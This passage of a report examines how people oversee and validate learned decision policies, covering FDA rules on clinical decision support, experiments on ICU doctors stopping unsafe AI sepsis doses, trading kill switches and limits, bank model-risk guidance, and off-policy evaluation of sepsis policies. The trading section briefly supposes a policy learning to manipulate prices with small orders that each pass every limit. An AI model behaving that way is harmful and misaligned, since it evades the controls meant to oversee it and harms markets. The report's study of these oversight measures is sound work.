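Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however good its explanation is, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency adds that urgency worsens automation bias, in which people may follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software did not prompt them (an error of omission).

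The 2022 guidance placed the limit on time-critical decisions under the third criterion, and the FDA moved it to the fourth in January 2026. Faruq and Deoras, two FDA staff members, confirmed in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that urgency is still a factor. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency's overall approach has not changed, and notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision is time-critical.

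The FDA's examples help only a little because they leave a wide gap. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is too urgent, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is not. A sepsis policy that recommends doses for the next hour is clearly urgent, and it would probably also fail the third criterion because it gives a specific treatment instruction. By contrast, the agency lists software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several suitable fluids as an example that can avoid device regulation, provided the professional can review the basis for the suggestions.

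### How often doctors stop unsafe advice

The fourth criterion rests on the idea that professionals with enough time and information will use their own judgment. Researchers at Imperial College London, including developers of the AI Clinician, have studied how intensive-care doctors respond to AI advice on sepsis doses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used cases presented on a computer, while *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated ward. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 doctors looked during what appears to be the same ward experiment, so the 2024 and 2025 papers should not count as independent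 evidence.

| | Computer cases (2023) | Simulated ward (2025) | Eye tracking (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86 | 38 | 19, apparently from the same 38 |
| Cases per doctor | 16, including 4 for practice | 6 | 6 |
| Source of the recommended doses | The trained AI Clinician, applied to past records | Written by the researchers | Written by the researchers |
| Explanation | The five measurements ranked highest | Four kinds, shown together | The same four kinds |

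None of the experiments used a live policy to treat real patients.

In the simulated ward, each doctor could examine a mannequin, read a chart and a handover note, and watch vital signs on a monitor. A researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw the AI recommendation, and then chose again. The doctor also had to decide whether to stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, which may have made the doctors more cautious.

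Four of each doctor's six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The researchers defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor sharply for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. In a pilot with other doctors, 93% of ratings agreed with the researchers' labels.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The abstract's higher figure of 92% includes cases in which doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose, but the experiment did not test this.

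Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing an unsafe recommendation. Those with less than five years of intensive-care experience wanted one 70% of the time, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors. A hospital that relied on junior doctors to supervise a policy at night would therefore need a senior doctor on call.

The nurse also tried up to three times to persuade each doctor to change their decision about one of the unsafe recommendations. Only two of the 38 did, both junior doctors who had planned to stop the dose and then allowed it.

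A doctor can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence as:

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. She has refused the recommended dose but moved a fifth of the way towards it, so her influence score is 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2. In the experiment, this score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Counting only how often doctors stop a dose would miss the influence of advice they refuse.

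The 83% figure may also be higher than it would be in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and each decision stood alone, whereas a real sepsis patient needs a series of decisions. Less obvious mistakes may be much harder to catch. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

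### What the explanations changed

Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. The eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the screen with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 19 doctors. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, doctors might be expected to study them more closely when a recommendation looks wrong.

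The full study also found that doctors did not look back significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after an unsafe recommendation. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose from what they already knew, without investigating how the system arrived at it.

Explanations may still help. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a real difference. They also showed identical explanations with the safe and unsafe doses for the same patient, so the explanations could hardly have revealed that a dose was wrong. The experiment was therefore a poor test of faithful explanations, which might have looked strange when the dose was unsafe.

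The four explanations were the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples. On average, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 overall, but rated the training examples at only 1.4. These ratings did not match how much the doctors had looked at each explanation. This mismatch, like the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, is a reason not to choose an explanation method by its ratings alone.

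The 2023 experiment tested the effect of an explanation more directly. Doctors prescribed for patients from past records, seeing either the patient data alone or the data with one of three additions: a chart of what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses and an explanation. The table shows how much their prescriptions differed from those of doctors who saw only the patient data.

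| Additional information | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

In one experiment, an AI recommendation changed the doses doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the advice. The experiment did not label any dose as right or wrong, so it measured the AI's influence on prescriptions but not whether the doctors made better decisions.

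The explanation was also weak. The AI Clinician assigns doses by patient group, so the explanation listed the measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This explained why the patient was put in that group, but not why the group was given that dose. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

Explanations can encourage people to follow bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. The participants may have treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality, which would be a form of automation bias. In a study of a tool for choosing antidepressants, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

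### When the policy and the doctor disagree

A sepsis policy can improve on doctors' decisions only where it disagrees with them, so some of its best recommendations would look wrong to them. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", where a system may do better than doctors on average but occasionally give bad advice, and doctors don't get the context they need to tell the good advice from the bad.

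Suppose a doctor and a policy disagree about 100 patients, and the policy's dose is better for 60 of them. If the doctor always follows the policy, 60 patients get the better dose. If she always overrides it, 40 do. In the simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. If she overrides the policy's worse and better doses at those rates, about 76 patients get the better dose. But if the errors are too subtle for her to recognise and she overrides half of the worse doses and half of the better ones, only 50 patients do, which is 10 fewer than if she had always followed the policy.

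A hospital also can't count every override as an error by the policy. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and doctors stop safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in the simulation. They would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. An engineer who treated all 295 as mistakes and retrained the policy to avoid them would mostly be teaching it to copy the doctors.

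Doctors also disagree with each other. In the eye-tracking study, before seeing any advice, doctors with the same information about a patient chose fluid doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml per hour. A recommendation can therefore be close to one doctor's choice and far from another's.

One alternative is to write down in advance which decisions are dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous decisions, then checked past intensive-care records to see how often doctors had made them. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has.

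| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

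Doctors made the supposedly hazardous decision more than half the time in two of the four situations. Some of these decisions were probably mistakes. In others, the doctors may have accepted low blood pressure because the patient was otherwise fairly well, which would fit the finding that such decisions were more common when organ failure was less severe. The AI Clinician recommended 20,079 hazardous decisions, slightly fewer than the 21,489 the doctors made. This does not show that it was safer for patients, because the count depends on the same four definitions of a hazardous decision.

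A doctor has a better reason to override a recommendation when she has information the policy lacks than when she simply prefers a different dose. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of a system that recommends more fluid because electronic records omit some fluid losses, although the doctor can see that the patient already has too much fluid. She might also know that the patient has cancer, that a reading came from a faulty sensor, or that the patient has refused aggressive treatment.

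For a clinician supervising a dosing policy, a screen that lists the information the policy did not receive would probably be more useful than one with a longer ranking of the information it did. Showing the gap in Q-value between the two highest-valued doses would also help, provided the estimates are reliable. If the clinician records her reason for overriding the policy, the hospital can later separate overrides based on missing information from differences of opinion.

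### Trading too fast for case-by-case review

A doctor in the simulation spent about five minutes on each patient, but a trading policy may send hundreds of orders in one second, so nobody can approve them individually. Traders and risk managers instead set limits before trading starts, watch for unusual behaviour and stop the system if necessary. These duties come from market law, not from the AI Act.

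In the European Union, the main rules are in the markets directive MiFID II and Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Firms that trade by algorithm must have automatic checks that block or cancel orders outside set price ranges, orders that are too large in value or volume, and excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a "kill switch", the ability to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

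An invented example shows why a firm needs several kinds of limit. A faulty policy buys shares 50 times a second, and each order is worth €20,000, just within the limit for a single order. By the time an alert appears after five seconds, the policy has placed 250 orders worth €5 million in total. A limit of €1 million on the total position would have blocked further purchases after 50 orders, or one second.

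In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers with direct access to stock markets. These brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to be duplicates, or appear to have a mistaken price or size. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, even when the orders come from a customer's algorithm. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The rule does not mention a kill switch by name.

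To use these controls, staff must understand the system well enough to know when and how to stop it, though they don't need to understand each trade. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Employees then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working correctly. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the Market Access Rule. Knight's software was not a learned policy, and its engineers could read the code. A fault in a neural network would have been even harder to diagnose in time, so a quick way to stop trading would have mattered more.

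EU law requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its trading algorithms work. They must also stay in contact with people who have detailed technical knowledge, and must have access to the kill switch or be able to directly reach someone who does.

Limits are weakest against harmful behaviour that looks ordinary one order at a time. A policy might learn to move the price by placing small orders and cancelling them, which can amount to market manipulation even though each order could pass every check on price and size. EU firms must therefore also run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, and anyone investigating an alert has to look at a whole sequence of orders to judge what the policy was doing.

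Stopping the system can also create a risk. If a bank shuts down a hedging policy halfway through an adjustment, the kill switch cancels the remaining orders but leaves the bank exposed to price changes, so someone has to be ready to finish the hedge by other means. The problem is more serious in intensive care, where abruptly ending a vasopressor infusion could kill the patient. A safe way to stop the policy there might be to continue the current dose, with alarms on, until a doctor takes over.

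Hospitals could also borrow the idea of fixed limits. In a 2022 study, Festor and colleagues tried to make the AI Clinician safer by retraining it with a 30-point reward penalty for each hazardous decision. The number of hazardous recommendations fell only from 20,079 to 18,929. A penalty just makes the policy less likely to choose an action, whereas a limit outside the policy blocks the action every time.

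Any such limit would need exceptions. A rule against giving the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure could harm some people with brain injuries, whose doctors may want their blood pressure high. EU trading law similarly lets a firm release an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. In a hospital, a second doctor could check the dose, if one is available before the patient needs it.

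## Validating a policy from past data

Limits and kill switches contain the damage once a policy is running, but before then, independent experts should validate it by checking whether developers built the model soundly and whether it performs as intended. For US banks, the main guidance on validation is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. Validating a policy from past data is difficult for both a bank and a hospital testing a dosing policy, because the records show what followed the decisions people made, and the new policy would have made different ones.

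### What US bank supervisors ask for

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To judge conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, including the developers' assumptions, judgments and choice of data. For a policy that sets credit limits, she would ask why the developers chose a discount factor of 0.9, why the reward counts profit after defaults, and why the policy can only raise, keep or cut a limit. She can find the answers in good development records even if nobody can interpret the network.

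The guidance accepts that a theoretical review does not suit every model, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some. This is sensible for neural networks, since their weights have no economic theory behind them. However, Atrey and colleagues showed with saliency maps how easily a plausible reading of a network can be wrong. Benchmarking a network against another model, such as a short decision tree, requires a fair way to measure how well each would do.

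Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default. But when a policy cuts a customer's credit limit, the bank never finds out what she would have done with the old one.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. A learned policy causes some of this change. Customers whose credit limits it cuts will borrow and repay differently, so the bank's new data will partly reflect the policy's decisions.

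The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank that wants to use a learned policy to set credit limits therefore has less official guidance to work from than it had a year earlier.

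### Whether the guidance covers a learned policy

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A default-risk model clearly fits this definition, but a policy produces a decision, such as cutting a credit limit, rather than an estimate.

A bank could argue that a deep Q-network still falls within the definition because it estimates a value for every action before choosing one. The argument is weaker for a network that maps a customer's data straight to an action. It would be odd if a bank could avoid the guidance through its choice of training algorithm, and a supervisor would probably not accept it, but a bank could read the wording that way.

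The guidance also excludes "agentic AI" without defining it. The agencies presumably meant agents built from language models, since they describe generative and agentic AI together as "novel and rapidly evolving". But reinforcement learning researchers called their systems agents long before those existed, and read literally, the term also covers a policy that changes credit limits without human approval.

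The OCC has since issued a separate framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) says that the April principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new document is more applicable to those that are. One of its examples is "a simple rules-based agent" with authority to initiate transactions. This suggests that a system can be an agent because of what a bank allows it to do, whatever technology it uses. On this reading, a credit-limit policy that acts without human approval would come under the November framework.

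The difference affects how often a bank should validate. The law firm Steptoe notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that, under the framework, validating a system only once has limits if its outputs vary or updates change its behaviour. A policy that a bank retrains every month fits that description. But the framework creates no new requirements either, so neither document would oblige the bank to do more.

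In April the agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. In June this was still a plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which also reported that examiners were asking banks where they used AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, published a request that mentions agentic AI, but that request is about how the agency examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The promised request on model risk does not seem to have appeared before the OCC issued its own framework in November.

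The Bank of England's equivalent, supervisory statement SS1/23, avoids the problem with "estimates" because its definition of a model allows qualitative output, which easily covers a decision to cut a limit. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The Bank of England also expects these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk, and suggests that they consider how explainable a model is when judging its complexity. SS1/23 sets out the supervisor's expectations but is not a law, while the US agencies say their guidance sets no enforceable standard.

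Neither text explains how to carry out outcomes analysis when the outcomes that matter never happened.

### Estimating results that nobody observed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of other people's decisions. One family of methods, importance sampling, looks for past patients who happened to receive the treatment the new policy would have chosen, and gives them extra weight. The weight of one patient's record is:

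w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ μ(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) ÷ μ(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, μ(a|s) is the probability that the past doctors took it, and T is the number of decisions. If G is the total reward in each record and there are n records, the estimated value of the new policy is:

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) ÷ n

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

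Suppose two patients each received two treatments, and the new policy would have chosen the same ones. Doctors gave each of the first patient's treatments to only 25% of people in her condition, so her weight is 1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.25) = 16. They gave each of the second patient's treatments to 80% of people in his condition, so his weight is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.6. If she lived and he died, the weighted estimate of survival is 16 ÷ 17.6, or 91%, because her unusual treatments give her about ten times his weight.

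The effective sample size is a standard measure of this problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these two patients it is about 1.2, so together they provide little more information than a single record.

If the new policy always picks a single action in each situation, any record in which a doctor did something else gets a weight of zero. When the policy agrees with the doctors half the time at each of 10 steps, the chance that a record matches throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 36,872 intensive-care stays, about 36 would remain, and each additional death among them would raise the estimated death rate by nearly 3 percentage points. With 20 steps, the chance falls to less than one in a million, and probably none of the hospital's records would match.

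A policy that agrees with doctors 90% of the time would match all 10 steps in about 35% of 10-step records. Past data are therefore better suited to evaluating policies that change little, but hospitals want a new policy because it might depart from what clinicians do. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a paper on sepsis treatment, likewise warns that weighted importance sampling varies widely when a policy departs from clinicians' decisions.

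The validator also has to estimate μ, because medical records don't include the probability that a doctor would have prescribed something else. Small errors multiply across steps. If the estimate is 10% too low at each of 10 steps, a matching record's weight comes out at almost three times its correct value. A lender can avoid estimating μ by changing the limits of a small group of customers at random. It then knows the exact probability of every action, but it has to justify treating similar customers differently.

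Fitted Q evaluation, another method, does not need whole records to match. It learns Q-values for the new policy one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

This resembles Q-learning, except that it uses the action the new policy would choose next, π(s′), instead of the best available action. The estimate is the average value over patients' first states. The method uses far more of the data, but where doctors almost never did what the policy recommends, its values are extrapolations that cannot be confirmed from the records.

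As a shortcut, some developers report the Q-values learned in training as the policy's expected performance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested this practice on policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Over about 450 training runs, the Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q evaluation. Importance sampling could not serve as a check because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients.

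### What the doctors knew and the records omit

All these methods assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. If it doesn't, the comparison is confounded, and more data of the same kind will not help.

Validating a policy from past data can mislead badly. Suppose two hundred patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are much sicker.

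| | Number given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Number not given it | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Less sick patients | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All, as the records show them | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet in the combined records patients who received it died almost twice as often. A policy trained on these records would learn to withhold it. Off-policy evaluation would then support the policy, predicting that the death rate would fall from 25.5% to 18%. But if nobody received the drug, 50 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others would die, or 30% of all patients.

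Training and evaluation contain the same error because they use the same records. A second evaluation method would not reveal it, and neither would data from a second hospital where doctors also give the drug to the patients who look worst.

Something similar may have happened in the stroke registry. Fitted Q evaluation estimated that the learned policy did slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0069, with a 95% confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Adding an intermediate reward raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 and lowered the p-value to 0.0002. Someone following standard practice could have taken this as strong evidence for the policy. The researchers then asked whether the gain came from better treatment or from confounding built into the reward, and their title strongly suggests that they suspected confounding.

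*EHR-MPC* suggests combining off-policy evaluation with a simulation of how patients respond, and argues that agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone. This is true if the two can fail for different reasons. A simulator trained on the same hospital records would also predict that the drug in the invented example kills people, so the agreement would be very weak evidence.

Doctors can supply some of the missing information. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that calculates how much removing each recorded step would change the estimate. Clinical experts can then check the most influential steps for typing errors, strange measurements or patients who don't belong in the comparison. The researchers tested the method on medical simulations and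 real intensive-care data, and report that it can identify limitations in an evaluation.

The idea suits data in which a few records largely determine the estimate. A doctor could read the notes of all 36 matching patients in a few days and might notice that ten of them had refused further treatment. She is less likely to spot a fault that thousands of records share, because removing any one of them would hardly change the estimate. She also can't learn from the notes what a colleague saw at the bedside but didn't record.

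### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, which recommends treatments for sepsis, is the best-known test of these methods. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It was tabular, with no neural network, although people often mention it alongside deep reinforcement learning.

The researchers divided the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions into four-hour steps and sorted the patients into groups at each step. They counted how often patients in one group moved to each of the others after a given dose, and how often they died. They used these counts to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward. They repeated the process 500 times with different groupings and used weighted importance sampling to pick the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. They then tested that policy on about 79,000 admissions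 from a separate US database.

"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" concluded that the treatments the AI Clinician selected were on average better than the doctors'. It also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations.

Even a useless policy could produce the second finding. Most patients with sepsis receive low doses of vasopressors or none, and the sickest receive the most. If a policy recommended no vasopressors for anyone, the patients whose treatment matched the recommendation would be the healthier ones, and they would die less often. Adjusting for recorded illness reduces this effect but does not remove it, because the record is incomplete.

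Jeter, Josef and colleagues replied to the original paper in 2019 with *Does the Artificial Intelligence Clinician learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They looked at the treatments the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients, which an average value does not show. Ji and colleagues later found the implausible early discharges in the same way.

Gottesman and colleagues, in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), recommended asking whether a system had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many records remained after the evaluation discarded those that didn't match the policy, and whether the policy would behave as intended with future patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the paper, so its recommendations did not come only from outside critics.

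Yoon and Shah (2026), in *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling*, summarise the criticisms of this early work, including exaggerated claims of clinical usefulness, the selection of patients, the design of the state, and evaluation methods that reward simple decisions too much. The last problem results from the weights. Doctors agree most about easy patients, so those patients' records are most likely to match a new policy all the way through.

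Researchers can check an evaluation method with little extra work by running it on policies that nobody would defend. If it scores random doses above those of experienced doctors, the method is flawed. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, applied a range of evaluation methods to sepsis policies and included naive baselines such as a random policy. He argues that researchers should also compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning and simple rules. In his simulations of four clinical tasks, commonly used reinforcement learning algorithms performed inconsistently when patients varied in realistic ways.

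### A rule for starting vasopressin

The most prominent recent study, OVISS, addressed a narrower question than the AI Clinician. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little evidence about when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide each hour whether to do so.

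The rule was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside data, doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of patients. The rule would have given it to 87%, typically when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute).

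Weighted importance sampling put the rule 31 reward points ahead of the doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. These points combine survival with blood pressure, lactate and other measures, so they don't convert into a number of lives saved. In the 628 California patients the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the rule could be much worse than the doctors.

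Besides using importance sampling, the researchers compared deaths between patients whose doctors acted as the rule recommended in a given hour and patients whose doctors acted differently, adjusting for recorded differences. Acting as recommended was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). At that ratio, if patients treated differently had a 40% risk of death, those treated as recommended would have a risk of about 35%.

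To gauge confounding, they calculated an E-value, which is the smallest influence that an unrecorded factor would need to have, on both the treatment and the outcome, to explain the whole result. For a relative risk RR above 1, it is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Because deaths were common, the square root of the odds ratio is the usual approximation of the relative risk. Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 gives 1.23, and its square root is 1.11, so E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. An unrecorded factor that made doctors 46% more likely to act as the rule recommends, and patients 46% more likely to survive, could account for the entire association. By the same formula, increases of about 27% would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

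That is not a demanding threshold in intensive care. The data did not record the source of the infection or when surgeons brought it under control, both of which can decide whether a patient lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention. A team that watches a patient closely may start the drug sooner and also catch other problems sooner. (A high E-value would not have settled the matter either. In the stroke registry, the apparent gain with the added reward had an E-value of 18.37.)

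The association also weakened when the researchers changed their assumptions.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when doctors acted as the rule recommended |
|---|---|
| Main result, outside hospitals | 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) |
| With features of the hospital and intensive-care unit added, Pennsylvania data | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
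| Steps of two hours instead of one | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

Two other checks went better. The researchers found no association between following the rule and whether patients died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, which the rule should not affect. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the doctors, so the method does not make every rule look better than the doctors' decisions.

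*OVISS*, a detailed critique on The Bottom Line, a website where intensive-care doctors review trials, focuses on how rarely the doctors' treatment matched the rule. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors started it, only 338 received it in the recommended hour. Those 338 were fewer than 4% of all the patients the rule would have treated. The analysis gives such patients large weights, which can make the result unstable, so the researchers capped the weights. The critique points out that capping adds its own bias and that outsiders can't tell how many weights were capped. The study also doesn't report how accurately it estimated the probabilities of the doctors' treatment decisions, although every weight depends on them.

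The training method had a related weakness because it did not penalize the rule for choosing actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. The Bottom Line also objects to the reward, which gives the same score to a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours and one who dies after 44.

Even so, the reviewer is enthusiastic about testing a reinforcement learning system on real patients, provided a human checks its decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues likewise say that bedside use would first require randomised trials. OVISS is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin. But a hospital that adopted the rule on this evidence would give the drug to nearly three times as many patients because of an association that disappears when the time step changes from one hour to two.

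### How far prospective trials have got

A randomised trial removes the main difficulty because it assigns patients to the policy's treatment at random, so doctors' private knowledge can no longer bias the comparison. Sepsis policies are still some way from being tested like this.

The AI Clinician's developers first ran it in "shadow mode", showing its recommendations to off-duty doctors who were not treating the patients. Their next study, described in Imperial College London's registration *AI Clinician XP2*, would test whether the system can run in real time on bedside computers in four working intensive-care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The study is observational, with 64 expected participants, counting doctors as well as patients. A 2026 copy of the registration lists it as not yet enrolling.

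It could not show whether patients live longer. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35% needs nearly 1,500 patients in each group. OVISS suggested a fall of roughly that size, and the real effect could easily be smaller.

Experience with other AI in intensive care is a reason for caution. For *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) searched for studies up to November 2025 and found ten randomised trials of AI or other computerised decision support, with about 100,000 patients. In eight, at least one measure of the care process improved, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse. Only two reported fewer deaths, and both tested systems that predict or warn and leave the treatment to the doctor.

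A learned policy has more ways to fail in a trial than a warning system does. If doctors override some of its recommendations, the estimates behind the others can become invalid. Yoon and Shah add that lactate results may be incomplete at the bedside and that staff may not act on a recommendation. A trial would measure the combined effect of the policy and these problems, which is what a hospital needs to know, but a disappointing result would not show whether the policy or its use was at fault.

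The hospital would also have to keep the policy unchanged throughout the trial, or at least know which version it used for each patient. Munoz and colleagues found that trials often did not fully report the algorithm's version.

### Backtesting a trading policy

Trading firms use backtesting, a version of off-policy evaluation that looks much easier. A firm runs a policy on historical prices and adds up what it would have earned. The SR 26-2 guidance lists backtesting as one type of outcomes analysis.

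Small trades are easier to evaluate from past data than medical treatments. A hospital cannot know how a patient would have responded to a different dose, but buying ten shares of a widely traded stock barely changes its price. A firm therefore needs no importance weights to calculate the results of trades it never made, although it still faces two serious problems.

One risk is overfitting, because developers try many policies on the same history and the best may simply have been lucky. Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of that return. Over five years of data, a policy with no skill has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 0, with a standard error of about 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45. If a firm tests 100 independent policies with no skill, the best will score about 2.5 standard errors above zero, or 1.1, which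 would please many investors. With 1,000 policies, the best reaches about 1.4.

Developers can easily make that many attempts in reinforcement learning, because each new reward, discount factor, network size or random starting point is another attempt, and they may not count the ones they abandoned. The AI Clinician's developers had the same problem because they chose one policy out of 500, so they needed a second database to test it.

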